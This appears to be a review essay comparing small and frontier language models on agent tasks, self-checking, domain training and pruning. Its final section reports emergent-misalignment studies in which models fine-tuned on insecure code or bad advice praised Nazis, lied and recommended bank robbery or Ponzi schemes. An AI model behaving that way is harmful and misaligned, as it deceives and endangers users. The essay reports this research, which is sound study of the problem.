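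The wins share these features, but the features don't guarantee a win. OJBench problems have a fixed form and checkable answers, yet VibeThinker-3B trails by 20 points. A computer can also check the results of command-line tasks, but the best small models trail the best frontier systems by almost 60 points. Researchers also have more reason to publish a comparison when the small model does surprisingly well, so we can't infer from a few successes how often a new attempt would work.

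## Where small models fail on long computer tasks

Suvarna and colleagues divided the gap on command-line tasks into three abilities: reaching a correct solution, recognizing one, and predicting success before starting.

### The tasks and the models

In a command-line task, a model gets written instructions and controls a computer by typing commands. Software called a harness runs each command and returns the output, and the model then chooses its next command. When the model finishes, a test program checks its work and passes or fails the attempt. Runs on such tasks averaged 33 steps in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

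The task mlflow-register involves MLflow, a program that tracks machine-learning models. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, passed it in 1 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, passed it in 29 of 32. OpenThoughts' task list places the task in TBLite, the easier of two sets, which has 100 tasks. Suvarna and colleagues instead place it in the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that at least one system has now solved every task in the harder set.

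The third model, Tmax-9B, is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (*Tmax*, 2026) trained further by reinforcement learning on 13,565 computer tasks written by another model.

GLM-5.2 is the only large model in the comparison. Suvarna and colleagues chose it because its weights are public, so they could run all three models under the same conditions. But it is well behind the best models on harder tasks. It scores 5.1% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, compared with 33.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the same harness. The gaps below therefore probably understate how far small models are from the frontier.

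### Solving tasks with more attempts

Each model attempted every task 32 times, with a fresh copy of the computer each time. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 passed 72.8% of single attempts and Tmax-9B passed 55.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. GLM-5.2 passed 92 of the 100 tasks at least once and Tmax-9B passed 84, a gap of only 8.0 points. Many of the small model's failures are on tasks it can solve but usually doesn't.

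Passing once in 32 attempts is a weak test, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would do it 81% of the time. The gap also narrows partly because scores can't exceed 100%. If we compare failure rates instead, the ratio between the models doesn't shrink. Tmax-9B fails about 1.7 times as often as GLM-5.2 on single attempts, and it fails all 32 attempts on twice as many tasks (16 versus 8).

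More of the gap remains on the harder set, where GLM-5.2 passed 62.3% of single attempts and Tmax-9B passed 31.5%. With 32 attempts per task, Tmax-9B passed 61.8% of the tasks at least once, which only about matches GLM-5.2's single-attempt rate.

The extra training seems to have made Tmax-9B more reliable without greatly extending what it can do. On the easier set, it raised the success rate of single attempts from 42.0% to 55.1%, but the number of tasks passed at least once fell from 85 for Qwen3.5-9B to 84 for Tmax-9B. On the harder set, that number rose from 50 to 55.

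The size of the gap also depends on the harness. In a separate test with three attempts per task, Tmax-9B trailed GLM-5.2 by 18 points in one harness and by 37 in another that requires the model to send individual keystrokes to a live terminal. The gap was 25 points in the harness from the main experiment, so the figure of 17.7 may be somewhat low.

### Recognizing a correct attempt

Extra attempts only help a user who can tell which one worked, and ordinary work rarely comes with a test program. Suvarna and colleagues therefore had all three models judge the same 32 attempts at each task, made by Qwen3.5-9B. Each model read the instructions and the log of each attempt, then scored it from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring attempt was the model's choice.

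On the easier set, choosing at random would give a success rate of 42.0%. Choosing perfectly would give 85.0%, because 15 of the tasks have no successful attempt to choose. GLM-5.2's choices passed 64.6% of the time, so it recovered this share of the possible gain:

(64.6 − 42.0) ÷ (85.0 − 42.0) = 22.6 ÷ 43.0 = 53%

Qwen3.5-9B recovered 28% and Tmax-9B 31%. Suvarna and colleagues repeated the test on the harder set and with attempts made by the other two models:

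| Task set | Attempts made by | Qwen3.5-9B recovers | Tmax-9B recovers | GLM-5.2 recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 31% | 53% |
| Easier | Tmax-9B | 22% | 23% | 72% |
| Easier | GLM-5.2 | 31% | 32% | 74% |
| Harder | Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 45% | 65% |
| Harder | Tmax-9B | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Harder | GLM-5.2 | 44% | 47% | 52% |

GLM-5.2 leads in every row, but its lead over Tmax-9B ranges from 5 to 49 points. The easier set therefore provides much stronger evidence of a large gap in checking.

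A small model can be very bad at judging its own attempts. On the mlflow-register task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had passed. The attempt it chose passed 3% of the time, no better than choosing at random. GLM-5.2 picked the successful attempt.

Repeated attempts may help a model little if it is bad at checking which ones succeeded. Suppose each model makes 32 attempts at each of the easier tasks and chooses one of its own. Based on the figures above, Tmax-9B's success rate would rise from 55% to about 62% and GLM-5.2's from 73% to about 87%, widening the gap from 18 points to 25. If GLM-5.2 chose among Tmax-9B's attempts instead, the success rate would be about 76%, slightly better than a single attempt by GLM-5.2. But this would take a lot of compute, since GLM-5.2 would have to read 32 logs for each task.

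In these results, the models judged from text alone. They could not run a test or look at the files, and the longest logs had their middle parts removed. Small models might do better if they could check the work directly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compared asking agents to check their answers with giving them a tool to do so. The agents used other AI models to solve problems in astrophysics and genomics. Even the strongest request raised the share of runs that compared the answer with some reference only from 19% to 22%. About three quarters of runs checked only the format. Adding a tool that scored the answer roughly tripled the share that used a reference and improved the results. However, the tool had access to the correct solutions, so an ordinary test would probably help less.

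Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily teach it to check solutions. Tmax-9B solves far more than Qwen3.5-9B but is only slightly better at choosing. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training it to produce answers barely changed its accuracy at judging solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to judge its own answers raised that accuracy to 62.3%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, though, both kinds of training helped about equally.

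With training, a small model can check an agent's work better than frontier models can. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes. When Scout chose among several attempts by a much larger agent on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, more than with any frontier model as the judge. Six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Small general models may check badly because nobody trained them to check, and checking could be a good use for a narrow model.

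### Predicting success

Suvarna and colleagues also asked each model for its chance of success before it started a task. The model saw only the instructions, and they averaged five answers. Adding the reported overestimates to the actual success rates gives the average predictions:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set, predicted success | 80% | 77% | 86% |
| Easier set, actual success | 42% | 55% | 73% |
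| **Overestimate, in points** | 38 | 22 | 13 |
| Harder set, predicted success | 63% | 56% | 77% |
| Harder set, actual success | 22% | 32% | 62% |
| **Overestimate, in points** | 41 | 24 | 15 |

On the easier set, the three predictions are within 9 points of each other, while the actual success rates differ by up to 31 points. The small models are more overconfident mainly because they make similar predictions but fail more often. The gap in overconfidence on this set therefore partly overlaps with the gap in solving tasks.

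The Brier score measures how good the individual predictions are by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. Each model would have done better by ignoring the instructions and always predicting its own average success rate *p*, if it had known that rate. Its score would then have been *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 for the three models.

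Frontier models can be just as overconfident on difficult tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 100 software repairs. After reviewing the finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% (true rate 22%), and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% (true rate 27%). Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced the overestimates by up to 15 points. Size still had some effect when Wiedmann and colleagues compared models of 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters from one family on the same tasks. The smallest was the most overconfident, and the other two were similar.

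### Breadth inside one domain

Tmax-9B was trained for command-line work and still trails much larger models at it, which suggests that small models lack more than breadth. Its developers also found that the training improved its performance on other work. With the same harness, its score on AIME problems rose from 72.2 to 93.3, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 46.2 to 55.3. Command-line tasks seem to draw on general skills that are hard to separate from those of other domains.

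Suvarna and colleagues' finding that small and large models fail in similar ways comes from using GPT-5 to sort failed attempts into categories. Three were among the most common for every model:

- repeating a step that had already been tried, when nothing had changed
- breaking an explicit instruction
- checking the work too weakly to catch the error

The small models' failed attempts showed each of these problems more often than GLM-5.2's did. Continuing to work after the task was finished or hopeless was about equally common in all three models. This pattern looks more like a general lack of depth than a missing skill.

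The categories are broad, however. A model might break an instruction because it was careless or didn't know the right command, and both would count as the same failure. Some tasks may also be too hard for a small model. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at token-auth-websocket, which GLM-5.2 passed 26 times. A model with a 10% chance of passing each attempt would fail all 32 only 3% of the time, so Qwen3.5-9B's chance was probably lower. Tmax-9B never passed 34 of the 89 harder tasks. Missing knowledge could explain many of these failures, which would mean the model lacks breadth within a single domain.

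### Deciding when to hand a task on

A user who can't run a frontier model for everything might give the easy tasks to a small model and the rest to a larger one. This only works if the user can identify the tasks the small model fails. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on token-auth-websocket, so a rule that sends tasks with predictions below 50% to the larger model would have left it with the small model. Having the model check its own work afterwards would not have helped on mlflow-register, where it accepted 31 of 32 attempts. In both cases the user would receive failed work with no warning.

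A separate classifier can make this decision for the model. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) trained one to predict when a 1.5-billion-parameter model's next step would be wrong, based on signals such as the model's token probabilities and whether repeated samples agreed. On 100 tasks involving calendars, email and files, the small model succeeded 48% of the time alone. Success rose to 69% when the classifier sent 30% of the steps to a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 82% alone. Sending the same share of steps at random gave 60%, so more than half of the improvement came from using the larger model for some steps, regardless of which ones. The remaining 9 points could be due to chance.

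Training can also improve a model's predictions of its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that received rewards when its stated confidence matched the outcome. It learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. That could be enough to decide whether to hand off a task, but the agent would still need another way to choose among its attempts.

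## Experiments in building a narrow model

A developer can build a narrow model by training it on a single kind of task from the start or by cutting down a general model. Nearly all the small language models compared so far began with general training, so their results don't show whether a narrow model needs it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) makes a general case for specialising. Its main argument is that energy is finite, so a system that uses it on a few tasks should do better at them than a system that spreads it over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy left for each one approaches zero. The paper's example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

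They also cite negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the tasks compete for capacity or push the weights in different directions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment is a clear example of the first cause, since junk text used up capacity that could have stored useful facts.

Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks improves performance when the tasks share structure. They recommend that systems first learn generic knowledge from unlabeled data and then adapt quickly to particular tasks. Their argument therefore supports specialised systems, but not necessarily training on narrow data alone.

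### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns the average performance of a learning algorithm over all possible problems. Suppose an algorithm has to learn a label, 0 or 1, for each string of three bits. There are eight strings and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. After the algorithm has seen seven labels, two labelings are still possible, and they disagree about the eighth string, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 256 problems, every algorithm gets the unseen label right half the time.

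This is a good objection to the idea of a system that excels at every computable task, which is one way Goldfeder and colleagues use it. It is a much weaker argument for narrow models, because the average gives equal weight to every labeling, and nearly all labelings of a large set of inputs are noise that nobody would want to learn.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) develop this objection in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most one random bit string in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself, but real data usually compress well. Real problems from different fields also share some structure. The researchers rearranged tables about advertisement clicks and airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. They proved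 that the networks' accuracy would largely carry over to new rows, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph.

Their result also doesn't show that one trained model should do everything, because a developer could use the same learning algorithm to train separate models for law and music. Whether those models would beat a single model trained on both depends on how much training on each subject helps or hurts performance on the other, which has to be measured.

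### A skill that depends on simpler skills

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which simpler tasks help a great deal. The task uses the parity of a group of bits, which is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

Suppose subtask A is to find the parity of the first three bits of a six-bit string, and subtask B is to find the parity of the last three. In the string 110100, the first three bits contain two ones, so the answer to A is 0. The last three contain a single one, so the answer to B is 1. The composite task is to find the parity of all six bits, which is 1 because there are three ones. A network that can already do A and B only needs to take the parity of their two answers, 0 and 1. Extra "control" bits at the start of each string specify which task the network should do.

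The actual task was much harder. Each string had 64 task bits, and each of the four subtasks depended on four of those bits. The composite task depended on all 16, and the network had to learn which ones. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right bits still does no better than chance. A single subtask has only about 635,000 ways to choose its four bits.

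Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. They then trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the composite task and its four subtasks, and 27 learned the composite task. Those 27 typically needed no more than 200 million samples, of which about 40 million were composite. The first 40 networks had trained on about 50 times as many composite samples.

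Training on the mixture probably helps partly because the first layer of a successful network learns the four subtasks and the second layer combines their answers. Two-layer networks learned faster than single-layer networks, even when the single layer was widened to match their parameter count. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks of the original width also learned the composite task from the mixture, so combining answers from an earlier layer can't explain the whole benefit.

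The experiment shows that training on a narrow task alone can fail completely where broader training succeeds. However, the extra training data contained only parts of the task, so nothing suggests that unrelated subjects would have helped. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a large body of text. A developer who knows which simpler skills a task requires could perhaps teach only those. For a model that sorts insurance claims, those skills would include reading ordinary language, which already requires training on a lot of general text.

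### Training on one domain's text

In real text, nobody has a complete list of the simpler skills. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, tested what happens when a language model learns from one domain only. They collected 18.5 billion tokens of bug reports, programming questions and similar text, with the code itself masked. They trained some models on this text from random starting weights and gave existing general models extra training on it. They then fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a message reports a bug. The table gives average scores for five of the models after 3.3 billion tokens of domain text:

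| Model | Parameters | General model, unchanged | General model plus domain text | Domain text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 73.4 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 71.1 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 57.4 | 66.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1.6 billion | 75.5 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 74.6 | 74.4 | 66.5 |

Across all twelve models trained both ways, the domain-only versions scored an average of 9.4 points below the unchanged general models. The domain-only versions of RoBERTa large and BERT large each scored about 40 points lower and seem to have learned almost nothing. Without those two, the average gap is 3.5 points.

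The general models also had a large head start, because their developers had already trained them on other text. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 3.3 billion tokens is about one token per parameter, far below the usual rule of thumb of 20. The smallest models got more than 20, and their deficits were small. RoBERTa base scored 73.3 when trained only on 11.7 billion tokens of domain text, and the general version scored 73.5 after the same extra training. Peña and Herbold also used the same low learning rate for both kinds of training, which may have held back the models trained from scratch. Their results make a good case for reusing an existing general model, but they are weaker evidence that models learn less per token from domain text.

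In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 topics. They trained one model on all the topics, then made 16 copies and continued training each on its own topic. They compared the copies with a single general model trained on the same total budget, counting the shared general training. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, skipping the general stage gave much worse results than training the single general model. Splitting after about 40 billion general tokens roughly matched the general model, and splitting later beat it.

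The general stage was still important at the best split. With a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter models shared 340 billion tokens of general training, and each then trained on about 24 billion tokens from its own topic. General text was therefore less than half of the total budget but 93% of each specialist's training text. Software sent each question to the most suitable of the 16 specialists, which together scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than a single general model on question-answering benchmarks.

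The comparison puts domain-only training at a disadvantage, because the specialists divide the budget. With 240 billion tokens and no general stage, each gets only 15 billion. A developer who wants just one narrow model could use the whole budget for it, if there were enough domain text. The result also reversed for models with 125 million parameters, which did best with no general stage. They had trained on so much text for their size that they probably had little to gain from a shared general stage.

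Specialised text also seems to work better when developers mix it into general training than when they save it for the end. Baek, Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, tested this in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). (This Baek is not the one who studied recursive networks.) They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. In some runs, up to 5% of the tokens came from a specialised collection of 300 million tokens, so the collection repeated up to 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection.

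| Domain | Reduction in loss from early mixing | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 23% |

The smaller model with early mixing did better on proofs than a model three times its size that was trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. Baek, Maini and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, overfitting began after about five passes through the collection. When the same examples were mixed with general text, the model could train on them dozens of times without much harm, so even unrelated text can help a narrow model. This didn't work for very small collections, such as one of 3 million tokens, on which the models overfitted during pre-training as well.

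### Skills that share neurons

If a general model is usually the best starting point, the next step is to remove what the narrow task doesn't need. This is hard because several skills often share the same neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers.

Suppose a network uses the number *a* to represent how much a text resembles Python code and *b* to represent how much it resembles a recipe. One neuron could hold *a* + *b* and another *a* − *b*. Later layers can recover *a* by adding the two values and halving the result. Although *a* and *b* are distinct, deleting either neuron damages both.

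Michaud and colleagues looked for this problem in their parity networks. They trained networks on two separate families of subtasks, each with its own composite task, and tried to keep one family while removing the other. They ranked the neurons by ablation score, the change in loss on the wanted task when a neuron is switched off, and pruned the lowest-scoring neurons first. Performance on the wanted task soon fell, so after pruning they ran 1,000 steps of recovery training on that task alone. This is too few steps to learn the composite task from scratch, so any recovery means part of the original mechanism survived.

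The two families were often entangled. In some networks, brief training restored some performance on the unwanted task even after the heaviest pruning from which the wanted task could recover. In others, the unwanted task was permanently lost. The networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, so a developer could not know in advance which outcome to expect.

A penalty during training can encourage a network to separate its skills. The group lasso adds this quantity to the loss:

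λ × Σ_*g* √(Σ_{*i* in *g*} θ_*i*²)

Each group *g* contains the weights θ_*i* attached to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If the first neuron's weights are 3 and 4 and the second's are both 0, the penalty is λ × 5. If the first has 3 and 0 and the second has 0 and 4, the penalty is λ × (3 + 4) = λ × 7, even though the weights are the same size. Training therefore tends to concentrate the weights in a few neurons and push the rest toward zero, so a developer can then delete the other neurons.

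After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with this penalty, the parity networks tolerated much heavier pruning. In the network where they tested recovery, Michaud and colleagues could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

They then compared ways of making a small model for more natural tasks, starting with recognizing handwritten even digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognized all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. For each method, they counted how many neurons and training examples a small network needed to reach 97% accuracy on the even digits.

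Pruning the general network worked better than both distillation and training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons. Cutting the network quickly to its final size and then repairing the damage with recovery training usually worked best.

In the language-model experiment, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python documents. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and gave it recovery training. They compared the pruned models with new models, some trained from scratch on Python and others distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The pruned models needed far less new data than either alternative to reach a given loss at a given size.

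Much of this advantage comes from the pruned model starting with generally trained weights, whereas the distilled student started with random ones. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which general pre-training of the student made distillation much more effective, but they didn't include such a student. They also didn't tune the training settings for each model size, and they describe the comparison as tentative. The comparison shows that a developer who already has a general model should probably reuse its weights, which agrees with Peña and Herbold's results. It leaves open whether pruning is better than distillation when both start from a trained network.

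A further test casts doubt on how much the choice of neurons matters. Switching off every neuron in turn takes too long in a large network, so Michaud and colleagues estimated the effect from the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight:

*ŝ* = |Σ_{*i* in *g*} (∂*L*/∂θ_*i*) × θ_*i*|

A single gradient calculation gives this "attribution score" for every group. Pruning by attribution did less immediate damage than pruning at random, but recovery training removed the difference. In one comparison, both versions lost half their neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. When the version pruned by attribution had recovered to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version was at 1.301.

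The skills needed for Python may be spread so widely that no particular set of neurons holds them. But inaccurate attribution scores could also explain part of the result. The scores correlated well with the true effect of removal for individual neurons (0.80, on a logarithmic scale), but the correlation was only 0.05 for the channels between layers. The choice of which channels to remove was therefore nearly random in both versions.

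Michaud and colleagues didn't test the digit networks or the Python models on anything outside their tasks, so the Python models, though smaller than the original, may not have been much narrower. The group lasso, which had separated the skills in the parity networks, made the language model easier to prune too, but it slightly increased the model's loss. The most efficient method overall was to prune without the group lasso and then retrain.

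### Pruning larger models for a domain

Choosing carefully what to remove matters more when the developer doesn't retrain the model. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of the parameters of Llama 3 8B. They deleted a neuron only if it had little effect on the chosen language, the chosen subject and the chosen type of task. Without retraining, the model kept 92% of its original performance at summarizing Korean legal texts, 83% on English medical questions and 94% at judging the sentiment of Chinese product reviews. A method that ignored the intended use did far worse.

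The result was not very narrow, though. Zhao and colleagues also pruned four models for particular languages and measured both the target abilities and general abilities in English. Dividing the scores after pruning by the scores before gives the share that each model kept:

| Model | Target abilities kept | General abilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 80% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 81% | 77% |
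| Llama 2 13B | 83% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 77% |

The models lost about as much of the abilities they were supposed to keep as of their other abilities. Zhao and colleagues count the surviving general abilities as an advantage, which they would be for many users, but someone who wants a model with few abilities would see them as a failure. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately protect general abilities as well as task performance, by combining each parameter's importance for general text with its importance for the task.

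Mixture-of-experts models look easier to narrow because they are already divided into blocks, called experts. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports comparable performance in a single domain with half of the experts. But *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that removing about half the experts in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did not lower performance in any subject tested, and that the best level of pruning was similar across subjects. Many of the experts that a single-domain model can do without may therefore be unnecessary in other domains too. However, the second paper used general text to choose which experts to remove, and this could hide differences between subjects.

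The most important experts do differ between domains. *PreMoE* (2025) ranked the experts in DeepSeek R1 by their usefulness in each domain and measured how many any two domains had in common:

| Experts compared per domain | Overlap between domains | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 80–86% | 50% |
| Top 16 | 28–42% | 6% |
| Top 2 | 4–16% | 1% |

A few experts seem to serve particular domains, while a much larger group serves all of them. A developer could remove the top experts for unneeded domains but would have to keep most of the network.

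Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found more specialisation at the level of neurons. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the output on each kind of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance. The selected neurons lay in experts that also served other domains, so deleting whole experts to remove one skill could also damage others.

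Some of this specialisation depends on the format of the text rather than its subject. Zhou and colleagues selected one set of neurons using multiple-choice questions and another using free-form text in the same subject or language, and the two sets overlapped by only 35% on average. A developer who used medical exam questions to choose which neurons to keep could lose some that the model needs to write a medical report.

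### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end with two accounts of what general models learn. In one, a model's generality comes from many separate circuits, each suited to a particular kind of task. It should then be possible to move the circuits for one task into a much smaller network that performs just as well on that task. Shared neurons would make this technically difficult, as in the example with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, but the circuits would still be separable in principle.

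In the other picture, a model relies mostly on a single algorithm in every domain. A narrow model would need nearly all of that algorithm to handle hard cases, so it couldn't be much smaller than a general model of the same strength. Its abilities would probably also be hard to keep narrow, since the same algorithm could be used for other tasks.

The pruning results don't show whether the network uses one algorithm spread throughout it or many separate circuits that overlap. Random pruning did about as well as selective pruning after retraining, which we would expect in either case. The expert rankings suggest a mixture, with a large shared core and smaller specialised parts. Tmax-9B's improvement in mathematics after command-line training also suggests a shared core, while VibeThinker-3B's uneven scores show that a model can become much stronger in some domains than in others.

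The experiments also leave the hardest cases mostly untested. The pruned Python model reached the same loss as a 1-billion-parameter model, which is far from the frontier, and average loss on Python documents is weak evidence of whether a model can fix a difficult bug. A better test would be to prune a frontier model for one domain, retrain it, and compare it with the original on the hardest tasks in that domain. If the smaller model did as well on those tasks, that would be much stronger evidence for separate circuits than its performance on ordinary cases.

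## What narrowed models do outside their task

Developers make most narrow models by fine-tuning a general one, and this can change how the model responds to requests unrelated to its task. A model fine-tuned to sort insurance claims could also become more willing to give dangerous medical advice, and tests on claims would not reveal the change.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves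 in harmful ways that its developer didn't intend.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. They suggested that the effect depends on whether the answers imply bad intentions.

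The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably a better guide to how often the model misbehaves.

Fine-tuning on bad advice causes more misalignment outside the training task than fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly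 wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to find in training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on 168 unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Whether small models are safer

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and on secure code, with two random seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three others showed this effect with one seed, and the remaining seven showed it with neither. With GPT-4o included, the size of the effect correlated with the number of parameters at 0.67.

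That result, which seems to favor small models, doesn't hold for other training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, though the larger ones were still more affected. Part of the test concerns human safety, which is close to the training task. Turner and colleagues, who also used bad advice, had already reported emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters.

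Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison with eight models and 13 training datasets. They measured eight behaviors, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behavior's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, is a shift of 0.18 ÷ 0.90 = 0.20. These are the averages over all behaviors and datasets:

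| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.31 |

There is no clear relationship with size. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because their correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters. Some of the differences may have other causes. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on ordinary capability tests, so part of its shift could be incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning adapters may have had little influence on it.

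A single misalignment rate can also miss changes in behavior. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors.

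### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Nearly all these experiments used deliberately bad training data. An insurer with correctly labeled claims has much less reason to worry, since the models trained on correct advice stayed aligned. Wang and colleagues also tried data written by people, which caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

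A model fine-tuned on good data can still misbehave when it carries a habit into the wrong context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on behavior that was appropriate in its own context, then tested in a context where the same behavior was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29–51%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. The tests targeted situations where the habit would do harm, so the rates on ordinary requests would be lower. But checking each training example for harmful content would not have prevented the problem.

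Results for one fine-tuned model are also a poor guide to how another will behave. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, with many fine-tuned versions of each. Average misalignment was higher after fine-tuning in many categories, but in many of those the standard deviation between versions was larger than the average change. An insurer therefore can't rely on the original developer's safety tests, or on a competitor's tests of a similar model.

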